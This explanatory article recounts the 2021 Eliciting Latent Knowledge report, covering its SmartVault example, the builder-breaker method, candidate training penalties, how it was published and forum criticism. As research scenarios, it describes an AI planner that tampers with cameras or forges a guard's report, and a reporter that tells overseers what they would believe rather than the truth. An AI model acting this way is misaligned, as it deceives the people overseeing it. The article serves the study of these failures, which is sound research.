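# How the 2021 eliciting latent knowledge report spread through an open document, explainers and forum criticism

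## What does the eliciting latent knowledge report argue?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A model that has learned to predict the world may work out facts that its overseers cannot check from anything they observe, and the problem is how to train it to report those facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, but credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, with having worked on much the same question for years. The report's stated contributions are a more precise discussion of the problem, a set of possible approaches, and an account of why each falls short.

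The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published the report in December 2021. Paul Christiano had founded ARC earlier that year, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Alignment Research Center*. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, the OpenAI Foundation notes, and contributed there to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to steer its training. He is now ARC's executive director, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours. She now works on the risk of losing control of AI systems at METR, an organisation that evaluates them, according to METR's profile *Ajeya Cotra*. Mark Xu worked at ARC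 with Christiano.

In a short announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Most of the report itself explains what this means, starting with a toy example.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead.

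The central part of that system is the predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions for the vault, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the forecast videos, highly if the diamond is on its pedestal and poorly if it has gone, and the engineers train another model to predict those ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video rates highly. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search, though a real system would use something more sophisticated.

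The pressure towards tampering comes from the search. The predictor's only task is to forecast video, and it has to do so as accurately for a plan that loses the diamond as for one that saves it. Some action sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief go but leave the camera showing a diamond. If both kinds of plan lead to the same picture, a search over pictures cannot separate them. Many plans are also too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so the raters cannot catch the bad ones by reading the actions.

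"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports adding more cameras because they would help, but it does not rely on them, for two reasons. Extra sensors may stop working as a defence once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own vault is unstable. Sending a human guard to look has the same problem, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and forges the guard's report.

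The report's alternative is to ask the model. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, something in the predictor's computation must track the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are the report's). So the engineers add a second output to the network, a "head" called the reporter. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and it learns to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. When the answer is no, the raters mark the plan down, however good its video looks. They don't need to understand how the theft worked, or ask what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", because the question is about where the diamond is.

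### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious way to train the reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the baseline, is to use questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that honesty carries over to the questions they cannot. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, its plans are simple enough for people to follow completely, and any tampering it attempts is glaring. People label these clips, and the reporter learns from the labels. The authors find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to build up an understanding of the scene, and putting that understanding into words looks like the most natural way to answer.

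To show how the method could fail, the report assumes that the predictor internally uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Some variables are observed (the first part of the video, the actions), and the net gives probabilities for the rest, including the second part of the video. The report assumes that the human labellers also think with a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack".

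The engineers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. In this case it would go through the points in space, find the one that holds the diamond, and check which human category that point falls under.

Training might instead produce the human simulator. This reporter discards nearly everything the predictor has computed, keeping only the two parts of the video and the actions. It then runs the human net on them to get what a person who had seen the same things would believe. On clips that people fully understand, those beliefs are true, so the two reporters give identical answers.

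Suppose the engineers collect 1,000 clips and score each reporter by how many of its answers match the labels.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clips, every label correct | 1,000 matches | 1,000 matches |
| The same clips, 5 labels wrong because the video fooled the labeller | 995 matches | 1,000 matches |
| A later theft that no viewer could detect; is the diamond there? | "No" | "Yes" |

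In the first row, both reporters fit the data equally well, so which one emerges depends on quirks of the training process. In the second row, the data favour the wrong reporter, because the simulator reproduces the labellers' five mistakes while the translator loses five points for answering those questions correctly. The third row is the case the exercise was meant to handle, but it never appears in training because nobody could have labelled it.

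Christiano and colleagues give priority to the first row because even perfect labels would leave a tie, which is enough to make the baseline unsafe. They acknowledge that others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated flawed labels, the problem in the second row, as the main obstacle. They see several ways to reduce labelling errors, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, or having an AI critic point out how a label could be mistaken. They also expect some tolerance for error if training already favours the translator. In that case, they estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate significantly below one in 10,000. By the same reasoning, five mistakes in 1,000 clips would be far too many for a reporter that needs all 1,000.

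### The builder-breaker game

That exchange was one round of ARC's method. A "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" replies with a test case that describes how the predictor and the people might think. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder may then contest the test case by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction in it. If the builder finds none, the strategy fails and the builder has to propose another.

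The report applies a worst-case standard, under which one coherent counterexample defeats a strategy, however unlikely that counterexample is. This standard explains the report's use of Bayes nets, which readers soon disputed. Christiano and colleagues say that a real predictor will be a messy mixture of heuristics, deduction and much else. They claim only that a predictor could use inference in a Bayes net to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and that a strategy meant to work for any predictor must also work in that case. They add that they tried a number of other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. They also doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter any easier to train, but the report contains no experiment to support this judgement.

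Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives two reasons for holding strategies to a worst-case standard. A method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Worst-case analysis also needs only pen and paper, so researchers can rule out many strategies in the time it takes to test one on a real model.

A breaker's counterexample counts only if it shows that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it "knows" the answer is wrong. Typically, the evidence for this last condition is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. The report offers no formal definition of knowledge and argues that none is needed yet, since every strategy it considers fails even in cases where people would agree that the model knows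 the answer.

The second condition, unambiguous error, defines the "narrow" version of the problem. A narrow question already makes sense to people and has a clear right answer for anyone who could see what was happening, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. The reporter may answer however it likes when a question isn't narrow, such as whether the diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety. If an AI can keep people alive and well and tell them truthfully that they are, people can leave the hard questions about what they ultimately want to their wiser future selves. An appendix develops this idea, though the authors describe it as rough. One gap is that narrow answers would not expose subtle manipulation, for which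 the authors offer only a tentative plan.

A solution must also be competitive, meaning that the honest model should cost only a little more to train and run than the original. Otherwise, somebody would have an incentive to build the cheaper system. This condition decides one of the rounds that follow.

### Better data, and where it runs out

The first family of strategies tries to break the tie with better training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the resulting clips using inside knowledge. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, an onlooker may well miss it, and so would a reporter that copies the onlooker. But a reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels perfectly and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

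Another strategy is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding until the operator can follow such attacks as well. This strategy may not meet the cost condition. Gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may produce some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than any process of explanation that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system could easily take much more compute to train.

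Imitative generalization is a speculative technique that searches for the change to human beliefs that most improves human predictions, so that people can reason with the best model the search finds. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people who adopted it would make excellent forecasts without being able to say what they were about.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then narrows the general problem to ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world, and the task is to find where human concepts sit in an ontology that may be quite unlike ours. The report compares this to being handed the source code of our universe by the aliens who simulate it. Discovering those rules ourselves might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code running, we might locate ourselves in it within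 a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues want a training procedure that works for any model, and being able to recognise the right correspondence wouldn't give them one. They say ontology identification could be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%, and they suspect that much of the rest lies with predictors that themselves contain learning or planning processes.

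### The complexity penalty and its counterexample

If data cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps their internal structure can. The second family of strategies adds a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalises some property of the reporter apart from its answers. The simplest version penalises complexity. In outline, training then minimises

answer loss + λ × complexity of the reporter,

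where λ sets how heavily complexity weighs. In the report's pseudocode λ is 0.1 and complexity is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, though the authors regard that measure as a stand-in. When every label is correct, both reporters have the same answer loss, so the first term drops out of the comparison and the simpler reporter wins.

There is good reason to expect the translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, including all the concepts and the relations among them, plus a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The translator only has to specify where each concept is in the predictor. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, can widen this gap. That translator needs only one concept, while the corresponding simulator still needs most of the human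 model to guess what a person would conclude.

In the counterexample, the predictor grows while the human stays the same. The simulator's complexity depends on how complicated human thinking is, so it doesn't increase with the size of the predictor. The translator's complexity depends on the distance between the predictor's ontology and the human's. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid bodies, translation is easy. If it represents the world as molecules, translation requires specifying which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and with atoms or fields that specification may be longer still. Its length has no obvious limit, so past some point the penalty selects the simulator, even for a single question.

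An appendix makes this more precise using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The translator must store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator must store how the objects behave, and the authors assume that this grows more slowly than the number of cells. If the objects are large enough, the translator can therefore be more complex than the simulator.

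That appendix assumes that the simulator grows more slowly and supports this with a short plausibility argument. The report concedes that the physics example is not especially realistic and could not continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. It doesn't estimate the size at which the penalty would stop working, so a complexity penalty could still work well for years on every system anyone builds. Under the rules of the game, the counterexample still rules out the penalty, because the builder wants a method that works at any scale.

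The remaining regularizers are variations on the same hope.

- Penalising computation time should hurt the simulator, which has to reason through the human model for every question, but the training questions may be easy enough that this costs it little.
- Penalising reliance on "downstream" variables, those the predictor computes late, should hurt a reporter that waits for the finished video, but what a person will believe can be settled before what is true, as when a robber first fixes the camera and only later decides whether to steal.
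- Penalising reporters that work with many different predictors should favour the translator, which is like a dictionary for one particular language, but a simulator can memorise a predictor that is simple to describe and give nonsense answers for all others.
- Penalising inconsistency across different inputs should expose stories that fit each clip but clash with one another, but a bad reporter might learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply.

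Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues say that a clever dataset might get around the one against computation time, and that their argument against consistency checks is very far from watertight. They had first thought that the main difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the time of writing, they believed that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In another appendix, they say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with no time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan for which even one of them reported tampering.

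### What a faithful retelling must keep

1. The predictor and the planner are separate. The predictor forecasts video, and the search for well-rated video is what turns up plans that involve tampering.
2. The questions concern the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and not whether the AI is "lying" or what it wants.
3. The reporter is an extra head on the predictor's own network. It is not a second agent that interrogates the first.
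4. A counterexample describes something that could happen. It is not a forecast that training will in fact yield a human simulator.
5. Bayes nets illustrate one way a predictor might work, and the authors do not claim that real networks are built like that.
6. The questions are narrow, with answers that would be clear to anyone who could see what was going on.
7. A solution must stay competitive, so a method that makes the honest model far more expensive does not count.
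8. The failure of each strategy in the worst case does not prove the problem insoluble, and the authors did not think it was.

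## How was the report drafted and published?

Some of the report's material came from Christiano's earlier forum posts. In *My research methodology* he had described essentially the same game of strategies and counterexamples. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* dealt with an earlier form of the human simulator. A good predictor must already contain a model of how people behave, and in this earlier form the bad reporter reuses that model to predict what people would say.

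Christiano and colleagues replaced the borrowing reporter with one that models humans on its own, a change they call a small step forward. They reasoned that a training method that only stopped the borrowing would not stop a reporter from building its own model of humans. The new version also needs fewer assumptions and applies to models in any domain, which made it easier to teach.

### Drafts and early readers

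"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" thanks Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and "especially" Holden Karnofsky for discussions and comments. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. He later said that an earlier draft had left him with many clarifying questions, and that the public version addressed them. No draft or list of his questions appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which passages he influenced. Two headings in the published text, "Isn't this oversimplified and unrealistic?" and "So are we just stuck now?", read like replies to a sceptical early reader, but that is a guess.

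Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that an earlier version of the report covered a much broader range of reasoners, including one that performs deduction in propositional logic, deriving new statements from old ones by fixed rules. They removed these cases because, as far as they could tell, none of them changed the picture qualitatively. A short passage on logical deduction remains in an appendix, where they still hope that a direct translator could learn the meaning of the reasoner's language, much as it would learn the meaning of the variables in a Bayes net.

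The cut left the main argument with a single running example, which must have made it easier to follow. It also removed most of the support for the report's claim of similar counterexamples in other test cases, so readers who doubted that Bayes nets were a fair test had to take that claim on trust.

### The choice of name

Christiano and colleagues considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", which would have tied it to the earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They dropped that title after talking to other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI. In another footnote, they explain that they thought their focus differed enough from the earlier work to justify a new term, and that they wanted one that would be more evocative for people who think mainly about machine learning. The word "latent" suits that audience because machine learning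 researchers use it for variables that a model infers rather than observes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* differs modestly in focus from earlier discussions. Those often dwelt on edge cases and sought a translation between ontologies robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states, while the report seeks answers only to narrow questions. Earlier writers also asked what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes as it learns. The report starts instead from a model trained by gradient descent, and treats this second difference as mostly one of framing.

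The authors also had a more technical reason for choosing the broader problem. Stating ontology identification precisely requires separating an AI that learns a model of the world and reasons with it from an AI that contains further learning or planning processes of its own. They had no well-defined way to draw that line, so they slightly preferred a problem that covers both kinds of system. They also give the argument against their choice, which is that a problem that broad probably can't be solved without resolving many other difficulties, so ontology identification, the older and narrower problem, may be more productive to work on.

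The report's title names a wider problem than most of its text analyses. After introducing ontology identification, the authors deal only with that special case, except in one appendix on learned optimizers. The new term "eliciting latent knowledge" also joined several others for closely related problems. The authors consider John Wentworth's "pointers problem" essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They say Yudkowsky's "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" discusses essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator.

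### The release

Christiano and colleagues announced the report, a Google document, on 14 December 2021. They posted the announcement on the Alignment Research Center's website and as a linkpost, a short post that mainly links to something elsewhere, on two connected forums: LessWrong, which hosts much of the public discussion of alignment, and the more specialised AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong lists the linkpost as a one-minute read.

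The one-minute post says that ARC considers the problem central to alignment, states the core difficulty in one sentence, and mentions that ARC is hiring. It doesn't mention the SmartVault, the reporter or the human simulator. To learn the problem from ARC itself, readers had to open the document, which the post recommended as the clearest way to understand ARC's work.

The post also invited questions "no matter how basic or confused" for the rest of December, a little over two weeks. The Alignment Research Center hoped to explain its research, and how it judges progress, in enough detail that people could start doing it themselves. The offer was unusual for a technical report, but it fits the document's format, which works through many rounds of the builder-breaker game and then asks readers to continue it themselves.

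### How long the document is, and how people can read it

People describe the report as anywhere from 50 to 100 pages long. Christiano and colleagues' document has 106 numbered pages when exported as a PDF. Lower figures may come from counting only the main text or from a different page layout, so a word count is a better measure. The text has about 252,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, divided approximately as follows.

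| Part | Share of the text | Words | Time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 36% | 14,400 | 60 minutes |
| Appendices | 48% | 19,200 | 80 minutes |
| Footnotes | 16% | 6,400 | 27 minutes |

Most people read technical arguments more slowly than 240 words a minute, so these times are minimums. The main text can still be read in an evening, but the whole report is closer in length to a short book.

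The report is designed for selective reading. It opens by stating the problem in a few sentences, then summarises its sections in seven bullet points, each ending in a link marked "(more)". Several sections begin with a similar list. Readers can take in the conclusions first and follow a link only where the argument seems doubtful. But someone who jumps straight to, say, the penalty on computation time encounters the human simulator without the example that explains it.

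María Gutiérrez-Rojas drew the illustrations, or "the good ones", according to the Alignment Research Center, which took the blame for the ugly diagrams. Part of the argument is in the pictures. One table shows an action alongside the predicted video, the human judgement and what really happened. Most of its cells contain only drawings, so copying it as plain text leaves just the column headings. The Center also explains its hope for the baseline strategy by referring to the coloured and grey parts of a diagram, so that sentence makes little sense without the picture.

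The report has 14 appendices and 114 footnotes. The authors tell most readers that they can skip at least one appendix, on learned optimizers, but other material outside the main text affects how one judges the report. The authors chose the strategies in the main text, all of which fail, as simple baselines to demonstrate their method. They put the approaches they found most promising, which had no clear counterexamples yet, in an appendix, and the main text mentions them only briefly.

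Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about the idea of examining why a reporter's answers fit together. If the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, people expect it to be there after 11 as well, and both the direct translator and the human simulator could give answers that respect this. The direct translator's answers would agree because the predictor's own computation links the two moments, while the human simulator's would agree because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. If engineers could trace why the answers agree, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart. Christiano and colleagues admit that the idea is vague and that they have no good account of what a "reason" is.

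Some of the main concessions in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" are in its footnotes. In the main text, the authors expect each variable in the human Bayes net to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables, and the direct translator depends on those functions. In a footnote, they admit that they cannot precisely specify what the functions should do, or even explain why they should exist. They consider this acceptable because they need only cases where the right translation is clear, and the Game of Life appendix supplies one. Another footnote qualifies their view that a messy, realistic predictor would make honesty no easier to train. Messiness might delay a training method's failure. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that fails on a pure Bayes net above 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy AI with up to 10¹².

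### Comments in the margin

Google Docs lets people comment on a passage in the margin if the owner allows it. No public evidence shows who could leave such comments on the ELK document in December 2021, whether any outsider did, or what they wrote. The web address in the Alignment Research Center announcement ends in "edit?usp=sharing", but Google uses that ending whether the owner has granted permission to view, comment or edit. The Christiano and colleagues PDF shows no margin comments, but exporting a document to PDF ordinarily leaves them out.

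On its website, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) directed readers to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum to comment, and the invitation asked for questions under the post. The document was therefore open in the sense that anyone with the link could read it. No one has produced evidence that people learned the problem by arguing in its margin comments.

### Compared with a journal or arXiv paper

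Machine learning researchers normally submit new results to a conference or journal, and often also post them on arXiv, a public repository of papers. Conferences usually limit the main text to around ten pages, which would have left room for perhaps two or three rounds of the game. With a Google document, the authors could include every round, give their own odds of success, publish ideas they couldn't yet make precise, and answer questions within days. These were considerable advantages for a work that poses a problem and reports no theorem or experiment.

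It is harder to assess how much review the report missed. ARC's early readers included people its authors knew and chose to thank, whereas journal referees are usually anonymous and can insist on changes. Posting to arXiv would not have added that scrutiny, because its moderators check only for basic standards and subject matter. LessWrong provided some review, but only after publication, so nobody there could delay the report until a weak passage was fixed. The site's moderators selected the Alignment Research Center post for wider attention, the site later listed it among the best of 2021, and two users wrote retrospective reviews.

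Outside scrutiny before release might have caught some small mistakes. In the Game of Life appendix, Christiano and colleagues write pseudocode for a human's prior beliefs but then start the human's reasoning from the predictor's prior. Elsewhere they say they will train the predictor with a standard objective, which scores its reconstruction of the video using the interpretation it forms after seeing the outcome, but their pseudocode uses the interpretation it forms beforehand. The surrounding prose makes the intention clear in both cases, so the mistakes don't undermine the argument. A referee might also have questioned more closely the Game of Life appendix's assumption about how fast each reporter grows.

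These slips were still in the document in May 2026, along with a footnote that breaks off in mid-sentence, a reference to "Section: upstream" that matches no heading (the section in question has "downstream" in its title), and the authors' hope of significant progress "by end of 2022". This suggests that ARC has left the text largely alone, but readers can't confirm it. Google shows a document's history only to people with permission to edit it, whereas arXiv keeps every numbered version of a paper, and the only date on the ELK document is "December 2021". One copy has a closing quotation mark that another lacks, and the copies don't show whether somebody corrected the text or the conversion lost a character.

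The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its later thinking separately from the report. When several researchers proposed approaches that the report had not discussed, ARC restated them in a new post and gave counterexamples to each. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also restated the problem in a few lines. Publishing separately kept the original stable enough to quote, but someone who opens only the Google document won't learn about the later discussion.

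The document has stayed online for more than four years, but whether it remains at that address depends on ARC and Google. It lacks the permanent identifier and dedicated archive that a journal article or arXiv paper has. It also has no numbered sections, so a citation to a particular passage has to rely on a heading or on page numbers from an exported copy. The text calls itself a "post", a "report" and an "article" in different places.

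Cataloguers have improvised in how they list the report. One online bibliography uses the opening paragraphs of Christiano and colleagues as the abstract. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the report as a working paper and the Alignment Research Center's announcement of it as a blog post. The entry for the announcement, a one-minute read, describes it as a landmark that surveys multiple approaches to the problem, but that description fits only the report it links to.

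## What did readers misunderstand or challenge in the discussion thread?

The Alignment Research Center invited questions under its LessWrong linkpost, which has roughly 90 comments. About 25 raise a new point. Most of the rest are replies, apart from a few retrospective reviews that users such as Akash and Vaniver added later. In around ten of the 25, the commenter asks for an explanation or checks their own understanding. Misreadings, objections and new proposals account for about four each, and the remainder offer praise or point to related work. The counts are approximate because a comment that starts as a question often turns into an objection.

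Many readers asked basic questions, as the invitation had encouraged. One asked what it meant for a reporter to do "perfect inference" in the human Bayes net, and another asked how imitative generalization gets from a change in someone's beliefs to that person's predictions. Others asked what the report's core insight was, or whether any algorithm could solve the problem even in principle. There were fewer misreadings and objections, but they show more clearly where the text was hard to follow or open to dispute.

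### Bayes nets

The most common misreading was that the Alignment Research Center's approach depends on Bayes nets, which were only a test case for it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, quoted the sentence in which the authors assume that the human labellers also think with a Bayes net. He took this to be a crucial premise and asked for a defence of it. He wrote that the authors had discussed whether a predictor might work that way, but that he could find no argument that people do. He later said that he had read quickly.

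He had still found a gap. Christiano and colleagues make two assumptions, one about how the predictor reasons and one about how people do, and promise to answer the objection that both are oversimplified. But the passage that follows discusses only AI models. Its worst-case argument doesn't transfer neatly to the labellers, because they are real people who reason however people actually reason.

Much of the report's argument survives without the assumption about how people reason. The human simulator only has to answer as a person would, and any account of human thought allows for a procedure that does this. How people reason matters more for the penalties, particularly the one on computation time. Whether that penalty hurts the simulator depends on how much computation it takes to imitate a person, which the report estimates by considering how hard inference in the human net would be.

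Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, made a related mistake in the notice promoting the post to a wider audience. Ruby called the report accessible and compelling, then compared it with MIRI's "visible thoughts" project, which aimed to encourage AI systems to think in humanlike ways. Ruby thought the two projects had the same goal but used different models, one using Bayes nets and the other language models.

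A reply corrected this, explaining that any solution to ELK would still involve training a machine learning model, which could simply be a language model. It added that the real difference between the projects was that the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works however alien the AI's thinking is, while MIRI doubted that such a method exists and wanted AI whose thinking would be less alien to begin with.

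A third reader, who had only skimmed the report, thought the authors planned experiments with Bayes nets and human operators, and offered them an open-source tool for explaining such nets.

Two of these three readers admitted to skimming or reading quickly, and the main text does say that real predictors will be messier than a Bayes net. But it also says that the rest of the report will discuss AI models that reason with Bayes nets, and the diagrams show little else. The authors had cut their other test cases before publication, so hurried readers had no second example to show them that the Bayes net was only a test case. Ruby's notice is also a reason for caution about the praise the report received, since a reader could find the report accessible and still mistake a test case for the approach.

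### Hidden states and incomprehensible ones

Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher, posted a short summary of the problem and invited people to find mistakes in it. In his version, each item in a large set contains an observation, an action and a predicted next observation, and the task is to label whether the action is good. Predictions can be scored automatically by waiting to see what the camera shows, but somebody has to judge the actions. Kumar thought the basic problem was partial observability, meaning that the observations leave out part of what is going on, so a labeller can't tell a good state from a bad state that looks good.

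Another commenter put the same idea into symbols. Let *S* be the set of possible states of the world, and let Camera be a function that turns each state into an image. Let *H* be a person's verdict on a state, good or bad. The person never sees the state itself, only an image *c*, so in practice the verdict is

H′(c) = H(the state that seems most likely, given c).

Many different states produce the same image, and tampering exploits this. Now suppose that a model *M* forecasts the next image correctly. For an action *a*, and with *T* standing for the way the world changes by itself, the model behaves like

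M(a) ≈ Camera ∘ T ∘ a ∘ Camera⁻¹.

Read from right to left, the model works back from the image to the state, applies the action, simulates what happens next, and computes the new image. Camera⁻¹ actually gives a set of states, so the model must also work out which are likely. Suppose a diamond on its pedestal and a screen showing a picture of one look identical on camera. After the action "cut the power", the screen goes dark but the diamond doesn't. A model that predicts both outcomes correctly must already distinguish the two states.

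Kumar separated two difficulties that are easy to confuse in this picture. In the first, the observations mislead, but a person who saw the whole state would know at once what to think of it. *H* returns the right verdict on the screen, and the only problem is that nobody can see the screen. In the second, a person could see the whole state and still not know what to think, because the state is beyond human understanding and *H* returns no verdict. Better cameras can help only with the first difficulty.

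All three authors replied, and their answers differed somewhat. The report allows different answers because its focus shifts. It introduces the problem with a hidden theft, which the owner would understand if the camera showed it, but later concentrates on how two ontologies differ.

The appendix on narrow questions comes closest to connecting the two. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7 in a way no human could follow, Christiano and colleagues still accept "randomness" as an explanation, since people expected nothing more. But suppose she asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stores such facts. Then it is false that he answered from what he learned at school. People can't understand the machinery in either case, but they already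 had an explanation for the second answer, and the reporter must not confirm that explanation when it is untrue.

By this standard, the reporter has to distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who are dead but still appear happy on camera. It never has to make an incomprehensible state comprehensible. The standard covers many cases of Kumar's second kind, but only those that involve some ordinary question.

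His summary also describes the labels as judgements of whether an action is good, which merges two steps that the report keeps apart. The report places the question of how good an action's consequences are well outside the narrow problem.

### Is it the same diamond?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on the same forums, doubted that there is a fact, independent of human judgement, about whether a diamond is still "the same diamond". Physics can describe where each carbon atom goes, but whether those atoms still count as the same diamond may depend on how people choose to use the words.

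If he is right, the two reporters are more alike than they first appear. Where the truth depends partly on what people would judge, the direct translator also has to contain some model of human judgement. The two still differ because the translator applies that model to everything the predictor has worked out, while the simulator applies its own only to the video and the actions.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about a chair in the appendix. An AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid objects that stay put. If asked whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago, the AI should say yes. If a thief swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical, the AI should not say that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it. In a third version, someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between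 7:05 and 7:06. The authors agree that people could argue over whether the result is the same chair, and insist only that "nothing has happened to it" is false.

So they drop the question of whether it is the same chair and ask instead whether it looks the same because chairs ordinarily stay as they are or because somebody made an effort to match it. A theft nearly always involves such an effort, so this answers Steiner's doubt for the cases the SmartVault was built to handle.

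The answer is weaker where the human explanation is mistaken. In another example, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the authors would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real does cause the pattern people explain this way. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, they would like it to say no. But they admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not accept a fuzzy case as a counterexample, since what the reporter ought to say would be a philosophical problem. This concedes a good deal to Steiner, whose doubt was about how many questions are clear enough to avoid such trouble.

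### The advertisement for paperclips

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to these forums, commented on a passage about subtle manipulation. After an exchange with Christiano, he wrote at the top of his comment that it was based on a misunderstanding and referred readers to an addition in Christiano's reply. He also asked the authors to clarify the passage.

The passage is hard to understand on its own because it relies on a scheme from the preceding appendix. In that scheme, a person uses the reporter to check that the versions of themselves who might exist tomorrow are alive, fed and unharmed, then chooses which of them to trust with the next decision. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and the chain continues for a long time. The AI then favours actions that it predicts the last person in the chain would like, rather than being told at the start what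 the distant future should look like. Another question in the thread was how this improved on a proposal Christiano had made in 2012.

The chain is vulnerable because somebody could corrupt it without doing visible harm. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips and makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, a person who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. No single day in between looks wrong, and the reporter can't describe the manipulation in terms the person would understand.

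Their proposed defence starts from the moment before the person sees the advertisement. The person could have seen any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them, so the future selves that each would lead to look equally trustworthy. If nearly all of those selves think paperclips are a poor use of a life and only one disagrees, the AI can discount that one. It can do this even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked or that it was manipulative.

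Readers could easily misread this approach in at least two ways. They might think the reporter detects the manipulation, but the report says it won't be asked to. They might also take the majority view as the test of truth, which a later example rules out. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, most future selves would be mad, and their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. The average view is therefore a default that other reasons can override, such as a preference for conditions like those in which humans have always lived. The report calls the approach plausible but far from certain, partly because the AI would have to reason about things an adversary might have done but didn't.

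### Do the penalties add up?

Holden Karnofsky, who had read a draft, asked in the thread about combining the penalties. The report seemed to suggest that most of the builder's moves help on balance, even though each can fail, and that combining several would raise the odds of success further. Karnofsky asked why, since a penalty that fails in the wrong situation can do harm.

Made-up scores show the difficulty. Suppose that both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training picks whichever has the lower total penalty.

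| Penalty (invented scores, lower is better) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 14 | 6 | Simulator |
| Computation time | 5 | 9 | Translator |
| Reliance on downstream variables | 4 | 7 | Translator |
| All three added together | 23 | 22 | Simulator |

Two of the three penalties favor the right reporter, but the third is so far off that their sum still selects the wrong one. Adding more penalties to the objective could help or hurt, depending on how large the errors are.

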